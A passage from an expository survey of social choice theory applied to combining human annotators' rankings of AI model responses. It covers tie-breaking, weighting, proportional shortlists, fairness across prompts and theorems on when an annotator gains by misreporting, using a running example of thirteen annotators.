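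With twelve annotators and five responses, both versions rule out a single winner, because 5 = 2 + 3 and both 2 and 3 divide 12. With thirteen annotators, both versions permit a single winner, because 13 is prime and larger than 5. More generally, the second version permits a single-winner rule for five responses when the number of annotators isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5, as with 7, 11, 13 or 17.

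### Choosing several responses

The condition is different for a shortlist, because renaming responses can move them around within the list without changing the list. Xia proves that, for complete rankings and a shortlist of size k, an anonymous and neutral rule that always produces a single list is impossible exactly when the responses can be split into blocks such that every block's size divides n and no combination of blocks adds up to k.

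For two places and five responses, the only splits with no blocks that add up to two are a single block of five and a block of four plus a block of one. The rule is therefore impossible when n is divisible by 4 or 5. It is impossible again with twelve annotators, this time because of the split 4 + 1. Suppose three of them rank A B C D E, three B C D A E, three C D A B E and three D A B C E. Moving each of the first four names along by one gives the same counts but changes every pair of responses; A and C, for example, become B and D. The rule is still possible with thirteen annotators.

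A longer list can remove the problem or create it. With six annotators, a rule that treats annotators and responses equally can't always name one of five responses, but it can always name two. With four annotators, it can always name one, but not always two. Both examples omit the unanimity requirement. A full ranking is the most demanding output because every renaming of the responses changes it. *Breaking ties in collective decision making* (2017) shows that, for n annotators and m responses, a rule that returns a full ranking exists when gcd(n, m!) = 1 and only then, even without the unanimity requirement.

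These results assume complete rankings. Xia also considers ballots on which annotators may stop early. In that case, for five responses and a list of two, the impossibility holds for every panel of thirteen or more. For example, if all thirteen annotators rank E first and stop there, the ballots don't distinguish between the other four responses, but one of them has to fill the second place. A developer who wants to avoid ties should worry more about annotators who skip responses than about whether the panel has twelve or thirteen members.

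*The Smoothed Possibility of Social Choice* (Xia, 2020) examines how likely the conditions are to conflict when an adversary chooses each person's underlying preferences and independent random noise is then added. As the number of people, n, grows, the chance of a conflict shrinks towards zero under a suitable rule, at a rate that depends on how ties are broken. With the usual tie-breaking methods, it falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n. For many common rules and four responses, a better method brings it down to about 1/n⁶. These results are for large n, so they don't give a probability for a panel of thirteen, but they suggest that exact symmetry is a minor worry for large panels if the noise is independent.

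### What a tie-break gives up

There are two standard ways to break a tie. The developer can fix an order of the responses in advance and favour whichever tied response comes first, which violates neutrality, or let one annotator's ranking decide, which violates anonymity. Bubboloni and Gori note that ties are common enough for this to matter, since Borda, Copeland and Kemeny are certain to produce a single winner only when there are two responses and an odd number of annotators.

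In many ties, though, the rankings contain enough information to decide. If the developer kept three of the five responses by Borda score, B and D would tie for third place with 27 points each. Breaking the tie by number of first places favours D, which has four to B's none. The better method in Xia's 2020 paper uses the most common ranking. Seven annotators share the ranking A B C D E, so this method favours B. Both methods treat all annotators alike and all responses alike, so equal treatment doesn't determine which to use, even though the first helps the minority and the second helps the majority.

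Xia's later paper shows that there is a tie-breaking rule that preserves anonymity and neutrality on every profile where any such rule could. The rule groups profiles that differ only in the names of annotators and responses, and picks one representative from each group. For that representative, it chooses a result that stays the same under every renaming that leaves the profile unchanged. It then applies the same choice to the rest of the group, changing the names to match. For complete rankings, a program can do this quickly. The rule is optimal only in how often it preserves anonymity and neutrality, because it doesn't consider which of the tied responses is better.

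In a truly symmetric profile, breaking a tie requires information from outside the profile. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) proves this for chess tournaments, sports leagues and elections at once. A rule that treats tied options alike can sort them into groups such that no symmetry moves an option from one group to another. Within a group, it must either leave the tie or use what Feys counts as arbitrary data, such as alphabetical order or a coin flip. The coin flip at least gives the tied responses equal chances, which alphabetical order doesn't. If the length of the shortlist is flexible, the developer can keep all the tied responses.

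### Unequal weights

Suppose one of twelve annotators is a senior reviewer whose ranking breaks ties, and the other eleven have equal influence. This rule isn't anonymous, but it always produces a decision and gives no response a built-in advantage. Bubboloni and Gori define a weaker kind of anonymity for such cases, in which annotators are divided into groups and the rule treats members of the same group alike. Their example is a committee with a president. Weights for experts or demographic groups also fit this definition.

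The strongest argument for giving experts more weight assumes that responses have a correct order and that annotators make mistakes independently. If annotator i judges each pair correctly with probability p_i, the most likely correct order is the one that contradicts the smallest total weight of judgments, where each of annotator i's judgments has weight log(p_i / (1 − p_i)). An annotator who is right 90% of the time then counts about 5.4 times as much as one who is right 60% of the time, and weighting them equally discards information.

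But someone has to estimate p_i. If the developer has questions with known answers, she can test annotators on them. If she instead measures how often each annotator agrees with the pooled result, she may penalize people who only have different tastes. In the running example, the four who prefer D agree with the majority's order on two of the ten pairs, and the two who prefer E agree on one. The formula would rate both groups as worse than random and give them negative weights, so their rankings would count as evidence for the opposite order. Relying on expert credentials doesn't solve this problem either, because the experts in the mental-health study disagreed about standards rather than facts.

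The case for demographic weights is that annotators are a sample of the people who will use the model. Anonymity gives the thirteen annotators equal weight, so if the panel over-represents some users, their preferences count for more than their share. Suppose the seven annotators who prefer A come from a group that makes up 40% of users, and the other six from a group that makes up 60%. Weighting the annotators to match these shares gives the seven a total weight of 5.2 and the six a total of 7.8. A and B now lose to C, D and E, so a majority-based rule keeps C and D instead of A and B.

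Such a large change from moderate weights is also a reason for caution. Any weight above 7/6 for each of the six removes both A and B. Whoever sets the weights can therefore decide the result, and has to choose which characteristics to correct for. Weighting also magnifies the errors of small groups. If two annotators represent a third of users, one careless ranking counts for a sixth of the total.

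In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out that developers also often don't know which group an annotator belongs to. They therefore define groups by first choice and try to estimate the groups' sizes from pairwise comparisons. Their condition requires the model to give each response with a probability of at least α times the share of people who rank it first, where α is at most 1 and measures how closely the model follows the shares. Neither RLHF nor Nash learning meets this condition for any α above zero, because if 50.1% of people prefer one of two responses, both methods, in their pure form, always give that response.

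However, the comparisons don't fully determine the shares. None of the thirteen annotators ranks C first, but the pairwise results alone show only that at most six do, because six prefer C to A. Kim and colleagues therefore can't guarantee exact proportionality and instead guarantee a weaker version. A developer with complete rankings can count the shares directly. The condition also depends only on annotators' first choices and concerns how often a model gives each response, so it doesn't determine a fixed shortlist.

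### What a minority is owed

Even without weights, the six annotators who rank C, D and E above A and B can still get none of those three responses onto the shortlist. Ranked pairs, Kemeny, Copeland and Bloc are all anonymous and neutral, yet all four keep A and B. Anonymity guarantees only that the result doesn't depend on which six people are outvoted. Protecting a minority requires a further condition, based on the group's size and what its members agree on.

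The philosopher Michael Dummett proposed the best-known condition of this kind, *proportionality for solid coalitions*. A group of annotators forms a *solid coalition* for a set of responses if every member ranks all the responses in the set above all the others, even if members order the set differently. If a coalition has enough members for ℓ places, the shortlist must include at least ℓ responses from its set, or the whole set if it contains fewer than ℓ. The six form a solid coalition for C, D and E, although four of them put D first and two put E first. The seven form one for A alone and another for A and B.

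The number of annotators a group needs for each place depends on the quota. The *Hare quota* requires n/k annotators per place, which is 6.5 here, so the group of seven qualifies for one place and the group of six for none. The list must then contain A, and the pair A and B passes. The *Droop quota* requires more than n/(k+1), which is 4.33 here, so a group needs five annotators for one place and nine for two. Both groups now qualify for one place. The list must contain A and at least one of C, D and E, so the pair A and B fails.

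Local stability likewise accepts A and B under Hare and rejects the pair under Droop, because six annotators prefer C to both.

The Hare quota makes sense when the annotators fall into k equal groups that like entirely different responses, since each group then gets one. It is weak when there is only one place. Aziz and colleagues observe that local stability under Hare then rules out a response only if all annotators prefer the same alternative, so twelve of the thirteen could prefer B to the chosen response without violating it. Under Droop, a single response passes only if it is the Condorcet winner. For a two-response list, Droop is also the smallest quota that no more than two separate groups can meet, because three groups of five would require fifteen annotators. However, it lets five of the thirteen annotators, or 38%, claim half of the list. Under Hare, the six get nothing although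 they make up 46% of the panel. For a list this short, the Droop quota seems fairer.

Protecting the six means failing Gehrlein's majority test, whichever quota one prefers. When the number of annotators is odd, the test allows at most one list of each length, and the only pair it allows here is A and B. No pair passes both Gehrlein's test and the Droop version of either fairness condition.

A shortlist can also satisfy one of the two fairness conditions but not the other. Suppose two of the four annotators who rank D C E B A move B above E. Now only four annotators rank C, D and E above everything else, which is too few for a place, so the shortlist of A and B satisfies proportionality for solid coalitions. But all six still prefer C to both A and B, so the pair still violates local stability. Local stability, however, never guarantees a group more than one response. If nine of the thirteen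 ranked A first and B second, solid-coalition proportionality would give them both places under Droop, while A alone would be enough for local stability.

A more serious flaw of local stability is that sometimes no list satisfies it. Aziz and colleagues give an example with twenty voters, eight candidates and five places, where the Hare quota is four. Four voters rank a first and b second, and four rank b first and a second, so both a and b must be on the list. Six other voters put the same three candidates at the top of their rankings in cyclic order, with two voters starting from each candidate. If only one of the three is on the list, four of these voters prefer the same omitted candidate, so the list needs at least two of them. The last six voters rank the remaining three candidates in the same way, so the list needs at least two of those as well, which makes six candidates for five places.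 Deciding whether a given election has a locally stable list is also computationally hard in general.

Some list always satisfies solid-coalition proportionality, and the single transferable vote finds one. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) describes a stronger condition, due to Markus Brill and Jannik Peters, that can also always be satisfied. Suppose every member of a group large enough for ℓ places ranks the same omitted response in her top r. Then the list must include at least ℓ responses that are each in at least one member's top r. The list of A and B still violates this condition after the two annotators move B above E, because all six rank C in their top two and none ranks A or B there.

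The expanding approvals rule satisfies the stronger condition. Each annotator starts with one unit of weight, and selecting a response uses up n/(k+1) units of its supporters' weight. The rule first counts only top choices and selects a response if its supporters have enough weight left. When no response qualifies, it counts the top two, then the top three, and so on. Among the thirteen annotators, the rule selects A at the first step, which leaves A's seven supporters with 2.67 of their seven units. At the second step, the other six all have C in their top two, so the rule selects C. The single transferable vote gives A and D instead. Both lists are proportional, but expanding approvals includes a compromise within the minority rather than the favourite of its larger part.

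### Proportional vetoes

These conditions guarantee that a group finds something it likes on the list, but they don't limit how much of the list it dislikes. Aziz, Guo and Lederer compare a buffet with a department's adoption of ten binding rules for supervising doctoral students. Guests at a buffet can ignore dishes they dislike, so it's enough that everyone finds something good, but every member of the department has to live with all ten rules. A shortlist shown to users as a menu resembles the buffet. Training the model on every response on the list is closer to adopting the binding rules.

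For the second kind of case, they propose the *proportional multiwinner veto core*, which lets every group exclude responses in proportion to its size. Suppose a group has more than ℓ × n/(m − k + 1) members, all of whom prefer every response in a set Y to every response in a set X. Then the list may contain at most m − ℓ − |Y| responses from X, or none if that number is negative. Intuitively, the group can veto ℓ responses and would veto those in X before any in Y.

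We can see this more easily in the example if we turn the rankings upside down and ask which three of the five responses to leave off. The quota for each exclusion is 13/4, or 3.25. The seven annotators like E least and D second least, and seven is more than twice the quota, so they can exclude both. The six all rank A last and have enough votes for one exclusion, so they can exclude A, which leaves B and C.

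| Pair kept | Solid coalitions, Hare quota | Solid coalitions, Droop quota | Veto core |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | passes | fails | fails |
| A with C, D or E | passes | passes | fails |
| B and C | fails | fails | passes |
| Any other pair | fails | fails | fails |

No pair passes both kinds of test, because the seven annotators are entitled to have A included and the six are entitled to have it excluded. The veto core's choice is B and C, which are nobody's favourites and nobody's last choices, although a majority prefers A to both. Whether that's an improvement depends on whether people can ignore the responses they dislike.

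At least one list always satisfies the veto core. Aziz, Guo and Lederer prove that the single transferable vote finds such a list when run on the reversed rankings to choose which responses to drop, and that expanding approvals can fail when used the same way. This supports using the single transferable vote, but they also note that, used in the ordinary way, it can keep a response even when all but two voters prefer a particular omitted one.

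### Fairness over many prompts

Annotators usually judge many prompts, and a group that loses on one could win on another. In *Proportional Representation in Temporal Voting with Ranked Preferences*, Hazon, Schmerler and Teh (2026) study this case and open with the example of annotators judging model responses. The developer keeps one response per prompt, for instance as a training target. If the thirteen annotators judge thirteen prompts and each group's tastes in style stay the same, choosing the response with the most first places gives the seven their favourite every time. A proportional sequence would satisfy the seven about seven times, the four about four times and the two about twice.

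A group that makes up a share s of the annotators and agrees on t of the prompts is owed s × t responses, rounded down, that at least one member finds acceptable. For example, a quarter of the annotators who agree on twelve prompts are owed three such responses. But a ranking doesn't show which responses an annotator finds acceptable. Hazon and colleagues therefore count each annotator's top r responses as acceptable and require the same sequence to be fair for every possible cutoff r. They also consider cutoffs that vary by prompt or by annotator, and the requirement gets harder to meet as the cutoff is allowed to vary more freely.

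| Who is protected | Cutoff | What the rule must know in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Groups that agree on only some prompts | the same throughout | all rankings for all prompts |
| Groups that agree on every prompt | may change between prompts | the number of prompts |
| Solid coalitions on every prompt | may change between prompts | nothing |
| Groups that agree on only some prompts | may change between prompts | no rule can guarantee it |
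| Groups that agree on every prompt | may differ between annotators | no rule can guarantee it |

The rule for the second row gives each annotator a budget of T/n units, where T is the number of prompts, and each selected response costs one unit. For each prompt, the rule looks for a response that its supporters can jointly afford. It first counts as supporters only the annotators who rank the response first, then those who rank it in their top two, and so on. If several responses are affordable, it picks the one for which the supporters' individual payments are smallest. If the thirteen annotators' preferences stay the same over thirteen prompts, the rule selects A seven times, D four times and E twice. With only two prompts, it selects A and then C, because the minority can't afford D and everyone ranks C in their top three.

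So the right choice for the second prompt depends on how many prompts are still to come. Hazon and colleagues prove that every rule has this problem. In their example, four annotators have four different favourites and the same second choice, x. If there are two prompts, at least two annotators don't get their favourites. Those annotators make up at least half the panel, which entitles them to a response in their top two, so x must win once. If there are four prompts, each annotator is entitled to her favourite once, so x must never win. A rule that isn't given the number of prompts has to choose the same first two responses in both cases, so it fails in one of them.

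Protecting groups that agree only some of the time takes even more foresight. Exactly those annotators whom the early choices passed over may agree in later rankings, when too few prompts remain to make up for it. A developer can avoid this problem by collecting all rankings before choosing any responses, but not if they train on each batch as it arrives. Even with all the rankings, Hazon and colleagues' only method for the first row checks every possible group of annotators, and thirteen people form 8,191 groups. They leave open whether a fast method exists.

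Individual cutoffs make exact fairness impossible even for four annotators and two prompts. Suppose the annotators rank four responses in the same cyclic order, each starting with a different one. Two annotators never get their favourite. They are half the panel, so they are entitled to one of the two prompts, yet for each prompt there is a response that both prefer to the winner.

A simple rule comes as close as possible to exact proportionality. Annotators take turns, and each prompt goes to the first choice of the annotator whose turn it is. If T is a multiple of n, the result is exactly proportional under every cutoff. Otherwise, if s prompts are left over after the last full round of turns, a group falls short by at most s(n − s)/n prompts, rounded down, and no rule has a better guarantee. Thirteen annotators and 100 prompts leave nine over, so the shortfall is at most two. However,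 the rule ignores compromises. It would choose E for two of every thirteen prompts, although seven annotators rank it last. It also isn't anonymous, because the response chosen for a given prompt depends on whose turn it is. Drawing the order of turns at random gives everyone the same chance.

All of these guarantees assume that the same people rank the responses to every prompt. In ordinary RLHF data, each annotator sees only a small share of the prompts, so a developer would first have to decide which annotators count as a group.

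## Theorems on when misreporting pays

An annotator can have two reasons to misreport her ranking. She may care which responses survive, perhaps because she wants the model to adopt a certain style or political view. Or she may care about her pay, which can depend on how fast she works or how often she agrees with other annotators. Nearly all the theorems concern the first reason. Most come from the study of voting, while those on reward learning start from human feedback for AI systems. The theorems show when a false ranking would benefit an annotator, but not whether annotators actually submit one.

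### Bonuses for agreement

An annotator paid by the task earns the most per hour by ranking quickly, whatever she thinks of the responses. A bonus for agreeing with other annotators is meant to counter this, but it rewards guessing the majority's ranking. Suppose the bonus depends on how many pairs she orders the way most of the others do. An annotator whose true ranking is E C D B A agrees with the majority on one of the ten pairs. If she guesses that most people like concise responses and reports A B C D E, she agrees on all ten. If both annotators who prefer E do this, the Borda shortlist changes from C and A to A and B, which are near-copies of each other.

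Such a bonus also does little to discourage laziness. In another invented case, the longer of two responses is better 75% of the time, and careful annotators independently spot the better one 80% of the time. Two careful annotators then agree on 68% of pairs. Someone who always picks the longer response without reading agrees with a careful annotator on 65%, so she loses very little of the bonus and saves all the reading time.

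Peer-prediction payments are meant to fix this by rewarding only the agreement that comes from judging the same material. One version subtracts the rate at which two annotators' answers match on different prompts. The annotator who always picks the longer response now earns nothing, because her answers match a careful colleague's 65% of the time whether or not they judged the same prompt. Two careful annotators match 68% of the time on the same prompt and 54.5% on different prompts, so they still earn a bonus for the difference of 13.5 percentage points. However, these payments depend on an annotator's own judgment being a good clue to what her colleagues will say. An annotator who knows that most colleagues have the opposite taste can still earn more by reporting their preference instead of her own.

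Payments can also discourage people from trying to steer the result. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) mention several schemes that extend an idea from auction design, in which each participant pays for the loss her report causes the others. They consider such payments often impractical and look for rules that work without them. The theorems below also assume no payments.

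### One annotator changes the Borda shortlist

When all thirteen annotators are honest, the Borda shortlist is C and A, with A at 28 points and B and D at 27 each. If one of the two annotators whose true ranking is E C D B A reports D C E B A instead, E loses two points and D gains two, which puts D ahead of A with 29. The developer then keeps C and D, so the annotator has replaced her last choice with her third choice. Lowering E did her no harm because E would not have made the shortlist anyway. The same lie also works against a reward model under the ideal conditions in which a Bradley–Terry fit gives the same order as Borda.

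One of the four annotators who rank D C E B A can also gain by reporting D B C E A, which raises B to 29 points and changes the shortlist from C and A to C and B. The gain is small because A and B are nearly identical. None of the seven who rank A B C D E can gain alone, but four of them together can get their two favourites onto the shortlist if three report A B E D C and one reports A B E C D. If all seven report A B E D C, however, their least favourite response, E, rises to 30 points and takes first place. An annotator therefore needs to know a good deal about the other rankings to manipulate the result. The experiments on what people understand about a rule deal with annotators who know less.

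On this profile, no annotator can gain by misreporting alone under ranked pairs, Kemeny, Copeland or Bloc. The seven already get A and B, and nothing the other six report can remove either response. Chamberlin–Courant gives the minority a place on the shortlist and keeps A and D. But if both annotators who prefer E report C E B A D, it keeps A and C, which they prefer to A and D.

A rule is *strategyproof* if no annotator can get a result she prefers by reporting a false ranking. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses an older idea to express this requirement in terms of a menu, the set of results one annotator could bring about when everyone else's reports are held fixed. A strategyproof rule always gives her the result she likes best on her menu when she reports honestly. Under Borda, leaving ties aside,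 the menu of the annotator who ranks E C D B A has four shortlists: C with A, C with B, C with D, and A with B. Her honest ranking gets her the third best of the four.

### Keeping one response, or all but one

If the developer keeps a single response, changing the rule can't solve the problem of misreporting. Brandt and Lederer (2021), in *Characterizing the Top Cycle via Strategyproofness*, state the classic Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules that always name exactly one winner from at least three responses, each of which wins on some profile. The only strategyproof rules of this kind are dictatorships, in which the same annotator's favourite always wins.

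Each of the theorem's conditions is necessary. With two responses, for example, majority vote among an odd number of annotators is strategyproof, because voting for the response you like less can only help it. But with three or more responses that can all win, any anonymous rule has some profile on which an annotator gains by lying, because an anonymous rule can't be a dictatorship. The theorem doesn't establish how common such profiles are or how large the gain is.

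The same theorem covers a list that leaves out one response. Choosing four responses out of five means choosing one to drop, and an annotator would most like to drop her last choice, then her fourth, and so on. Her ranking of the responses therefore determines her ranking of the five possible lists without further assumptions.

For lists between these extremes, an annotator's ranking of responses doesn't determine her ranking of lists. Suppose she ranks the responses A B C D E and is comparing the list A and D with the list B and C. If she will pick one response from the list herself, she wants A and D. If the developer will train the model on both responses, she may prefer B and C. If an expert will pick one, her preference depends on what she thinks the expert likes. Any theorem about such lists has to assume how annotators compare them, and it applies only to annotators who fit that assumption.

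### Lists whose length the rule decides

John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz proved a theorem in 2000 about annotators who compare lists by their best or worst responses. It covers rules that may select any number of responses from a pool of at least three, provided that each response is the only one selected on some profile. If no annotator can ever misreport to get a list whose best or worst response she ranks higher, then there is an annotator whose first choice is always on the list. If the rule is also anonymous, every annotator's first choice must always be on the list, which for the thirteen annotators means at least A, D and E. A rule that selects exactly the first choices meets the requirement, but with a large panel of varied tastes it might hardly shorten the pool.

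The theorem doesn't apply to a fixed length of two or more, because no response can then be the only one selected.

Brandt and Lederer also question the way it compares lists. It implies that an annotator who prefers A to B to C would lie to replace the list A and C with B alone. A pessimist would, but someone who expects A to be the final choice wouldn't. They use a more cautious comparison, which they attribute to Peter Fishburn. An annotator prefers list X to list Y if

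- she prefers every response that is only on X to everything on Y, and
- she prefers everything on X to every response that is only on Y.

One justification is that somebody else will later choose from the shortlist, using a ranking the annotator doesn't know. She prefers shortlist X to shortlist Y if X never leads to a worse final choice, whatever that ranking is, and sometimes leads to a better one. This fits a shortlist that goes to an expert.

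By this standard, the annotator didn't gain from the lie that got D onto the Borda shortlist. An expert who ranks D first and C second would pick C from the honest shortlist of C and A, but D from the shortlist of C and D that her lie produced. She prefers C to D, so with this expert the lie leaves her worse off.

Even so, most common rules fail Fishburn's test. In Brandt and Lederer's example, two annotators rank A B C, two rank C A B, and one ranks B C A. A rule that selects the response with the most first places has a tie between A and C, so it selects both. If the fifth annotator reports C B A, it selects only C, dropping A, her last choice. Under Borda, A has six points, C has five and B has four, so the rule selects only A. The same lie lifts C to six points, and the list becomes A and C. Both changes can help her and cannot hurt her, whoever makes the final choice from the list.

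The *top cycle* passes the test. It is the smallest set of responses in which each member beats every response outside the set by a majority. When there is a Condorcet winner, the set contains only that response, so for the thirteen annotators it contains only A. In a cycle of three responses, it contains all three.

To see why lying doesn't help, suppose an annotator's lie shrinks the top cycle from Y to a smaller set X, and she prefers everything in X to everything that dropped out. Her honest ranking already put X above those responses, so the lie can't have gained X any votes against them. X must therefore have beaten them by a majority when she was honest. The top cycle would then have been X or a smaller set, which contradicts the assumption that it was Y. A similar argument covers lies that add responses.

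Brandt and Lederer prove that the top cycle is the only rule that is strategyproof in Fishburn's sense and meets three further conditions. The result must depend only on the size of the majority for each pair, duplicating the whole panel must not change it, and every possible set of responses must be the result for some collection of rankings.

However, the top cycle can include a response that every annotator likes less than some other response. Removing all such responses before taking the top cycle fixes this and keeps the rule strategyproof, but the opposite order doesn't do both. The top cycle also gives the developer no control over the shortlist's length. If she wants two responses based on the thirteen annotators' rankings, she gets only A, and the theorem doesn't cover whatever method she uses to add a second.

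It also doesn't cover an annotator who will choose from the list herself. Suppose the fifth annotator's true ranking is B A C, and the other four still rank A B C or C A B. If she reports honestly, A beats both other responses and is the only one listed. If she reports B C A, C beats A by 3 to 2 and the three responses form a cycle, so all three are listed. Under Fishburn's comparison, this isn't a gain, because the list now also includes C, her last choice. But she can now choose B, her favourite.

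### Proportional lists of fixed length

The theorem closest to an ordinary shortlist uses approvals instead of rankings. *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections* (Peters, 2021) begins by contrasting two rules. Keeping the responses with the most approvals is strategyproof if annotators want as many of their approved responses on the list as possible, since withholding an approval can only hurt a response they like. But this rule can leave a large minority with none of their approved responses on the list. Proportional approval voting protects minorities but can be manipulated. It gives each annotator one point for her first approved response on the list, half a point for the second, a third for the third and so on, and chooses the list with the most points in total.

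In his example, three annotators approve A, B and C, two approve A, B and D, and the shortlist has three places. The rule selects A, B and C, which scores 8.5 points against 8.17 for A, B and D. If one of the two annotators who like D reports approving only D, then A, B and D wins by 7.33 to 7, and she gets all three responses she likes. She can leave out A and B because the others' approvals are enough to select them, and her ballot then counts fully towards D.

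Peters proves that no rule can avoid this trade-off entirely. If the list has at least three places, the number of annotators is a multiple of the number of places, and there are more responses than places, no rule meets all three of these conditions:

- If at least n/k annotators approve one response and nothing else, and nobody else approves it, that response makes the list.
- A response that nobody approves doesn't make the list, as long as enough others have approvals to fill it.
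- No annotator can withdraw some of her approvals and thereby keep every response she likes on the list and gain another.

(He added the second condition in 2020, after readers found a gap in the original proof.)

The third condition assumes very little about how annotators compare lists. Whether an annotator counts the approved responses on a list or cares about some much more than others, she would usually welcome an extra one while keeping the rest. The theorem therefore covers most annotators who care only about the shortlist. The exception is an annotator who detests some of the responses she didn't approve, since she might not want an extra approved response if one of those came with it. Her approvals don't reveal this, because, as Lackner and Skowron (2022) point out in *Multi-Winner Voting with Approval Preferences*, she may be either neutral about the remaining responses or opposed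 to them.

The theorem doesn't cover the running example, because the annotators give rankings, the list has only two places, and the number of annotators, thirteen, isn't a multiple of two. It would cover a panel of twelve who use approvals to choose three of five responses. The theorem only suggests that proportional rules based on rankings may have the same weakness, but the Chamberlin–Courant example shows that at least one of them does.

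### Merged rankings

Many rules first merge the annotators' rankings into a single ranking, which the developer can then cut off after the second or third place. In *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, Lederer (2026) asks whether such a rule can be strategyproof. He assumes that an annotator wants the merged ranking to disagree with her own on as few pairs of responses as possible. The number of pairs on which two rankings disagree is their *Kemeny distance*.

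His main theorem concerns anonymous rules that respect unanimity, meaning that if every annotator prefers one response to another, the merged ranking does too. No such rule is strategyproof in either of these cases:

- there are five or more responses and an even number of annotators;
- there are four responses and the number of annotators is a multiple of four.

The proof relied on a computer. For two annotators and five responses, Lederer turned the question into a logical formula with 227,880 variables and about 59 million clauses, and a program showed in under a minute that the formula cannot be satisfied. The program showed the same for the case of four annotators and four responses, and arguments by hand extend both results to larger numbers. The shortest human-readable proof is more than 20 pages long, so a proof checker has also verified the theorem.

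The main theorem doesn't cover thirteen annotators because thirteen is odd. The restriction matters, since strategyproof rules of the required kind exist for four responses and three or five annotators. Two related results do cover thirteen. One uses a stronger form of unanimity, in which the merged ranking must put one response above another whenever all annotators but one prefer it. No anonymous rule with this property is strategyproof for five or more responses and an odd number of annotators from three up. If one existed for thirteen annotators, fixing one person's ranking would give a rule for twelve that the main theorem rules out. Borda has the stronger property here. If twelve of the thirteen annotators prefer one response to another, they give it a lead of at least twelve points, and the last annotator can reduce that lead by at most four.

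The other result concerns rules that return the majority's order whenever the pairwise majorities form a consistent ranking, as Kemeny, Copeland and ranked pairs do. Lederer proves that no such rule is strategyproof for four or more responses and at least nine annotators, though the theorem doesn't cover panels of 10, 12, 14 or 16. This theorem doesn't require anonymity.

Dropping the main theorem's anonymity requirement allows some strategyproof rules. Athanasoglou, Bonkoungou and Ehlers (2025), in *Strategy-proof preference aggregation and the anonymity-neutrality tradeoff*, construct "semi-dictator" rules, which give one annotator far more influence than the rest but let the others limit that influence. These rules treat all responses alike and respect unanimity. A developer with a trusted senior reviewer might accept such a rule, but it would defeat the purpose of asking a varied panel.

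### Does a better ranking mean a better shortlist?

An annotator who cares only about the shortlist is indifferent to the order of the responses below the cut, but the Kemeny distance counts every pair equally. Athanasoglou and colleagues warn that this distance can misrepresent people's preferences when a merged ranking is used to pick one candidate. For example, the merged rankings B A C and A C B are equally far from the ranking of an annotator who ranks A B C. If the developer keeps one response, she prefers A C B because it selects A. If the developer keeps two, she prefers B A C because it selects A and B instead of A and C.

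Sometimes a misreport pays by both measures. Lederer gives an example in which five annotators rank four responses as A B C D, C D A B, D B A C, B C D A and A D C B. Kemeny's rule returns D A B C. If the fourth annotator swaps her first two responses and reports C B D A, the rule returns C D A B, which disagrees with her true ranking on three pairs instead of four. A shortlist of two changes from D and A to C and D. She prefers C to D and D to A, so this is a gain even by Fishburn's cautious comparison.

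A misreport that brings the merged ranking closer to an annotator's own can still give her a worse shortlist. In the last step of the proof for majority-based rules, an annotator's true ranking is D B A C. By reporting D B C A, she changes the merged ranking from A D C B to D C B A, which disagrees with hers on two pairs instead of three. But a shortlist of two changes from A and D to D and C, which is worse for her because she prefers A to C. That step of the proof therefore fails for an annotator who cares only about a shortlist of two, although it works for shortlists of one or three.

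Conversely, an annotator can gain a better top response by misreporting even when the pooled ranking gets no closer to hers. With three responses, Kemeny's rule is strategyproof by Lederer's measure if the developer breaks ties suitably, but the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem still applies to its choice of first place. In the earlier example, two of the five annotators rank A B C, two rank C A B and one ranks B C A. Kemeny's rule ties A B C with C A B. If the tie-break favours A B C, the fifth annotator can report C B A and make C A B the outright winner. Each of the tied rankings disagrees with her true ranking on two pairs, so she gains nothing by the Kemeny distance. But if the developer keeps only the top response, her misreport replaces A with C, which she prefers.

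The theorems on merged rankings do not settle whether a given shortlist is safe from manipulation. Lederer leaves open whether other ways of weighting the places in a ranking would allow attractive strategyproof rules.

### How much a lie can gain

Even if every reasonable rule can be manipulated, annotators may have less to gain from lying under some rules than others. Lederer measures this with the *incentive ratio*. For any lie, take the quotient to be the number of pairs on which the merged ranking agrees with the annotator's true ranking when she lies, divided by the number when she is honest. The incentive ratio is the largest value of this quotient over all profiles, all lies and any number of annotators. It equals 1 if the rule is strategyproof.

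| Rule | Ratio for m responses (m at least 4) | Ratio for five responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Borda and other rules that give points for each place | unlimited | unlimited |
| Kemeny | between m(m − 1)/2 − m and m(m − 1)/2 | between 5 and 10 |
| Minimal Compromise | m − 2 | 3 |

Borda's ratio is unlimited because an annotator who disagrees with the merged ranking on every pair can change it in her favour by lying, and any gain from zero is an infinite ratio. Under Kemeny's rule, an annotator in that position can't change the merged ranking. These are worst cases. If D wins the tie with B in the honest ranking, the lie in the Borda example raised the annotator's agreement from four pairs to five, a ratio of only 1.25.

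Minimal Compromise orders responses by the worst place that any annotator gives them. Lederer shows that its ratio is the lowest possible among rules that respect unanimity and score each response by how often it appears in each place. The rule is still unsafe for a shortlist, because any annotator can easily change the list by ranking one response last. For the thirteen annotators, C comes first because nobody ranks it below third, and B and D tie for second because each has a worst place of fourth. Any one of the seven can report A B C E D, which puts D last and gives B second place. Any one of the four who rank D C E B A can report D C E A B, which puts B last and gives D second place.

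### Strategic annotators in reward learning

In RLHF, annotators may care about how the trained model behaves rather than which responses make the shortlist. Kleine Buening and colleagues study this case. Each annotator compares pairs of responses, and her true reward for a response is a weighted sum of known features. The developer wants to maximise the average reward across annotators, but each annotator may try to pull the model towards her own taste by answering as if her weights were different.

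Two existing methods for learning from diverse annotators have been shown not to be strategyproof. For one of them, a single strategic annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the example given, she strongly disagrees with the others and exaggerates her preference about a feature that affects nobody's reward, not even her own. This gives her a large influence on the model.

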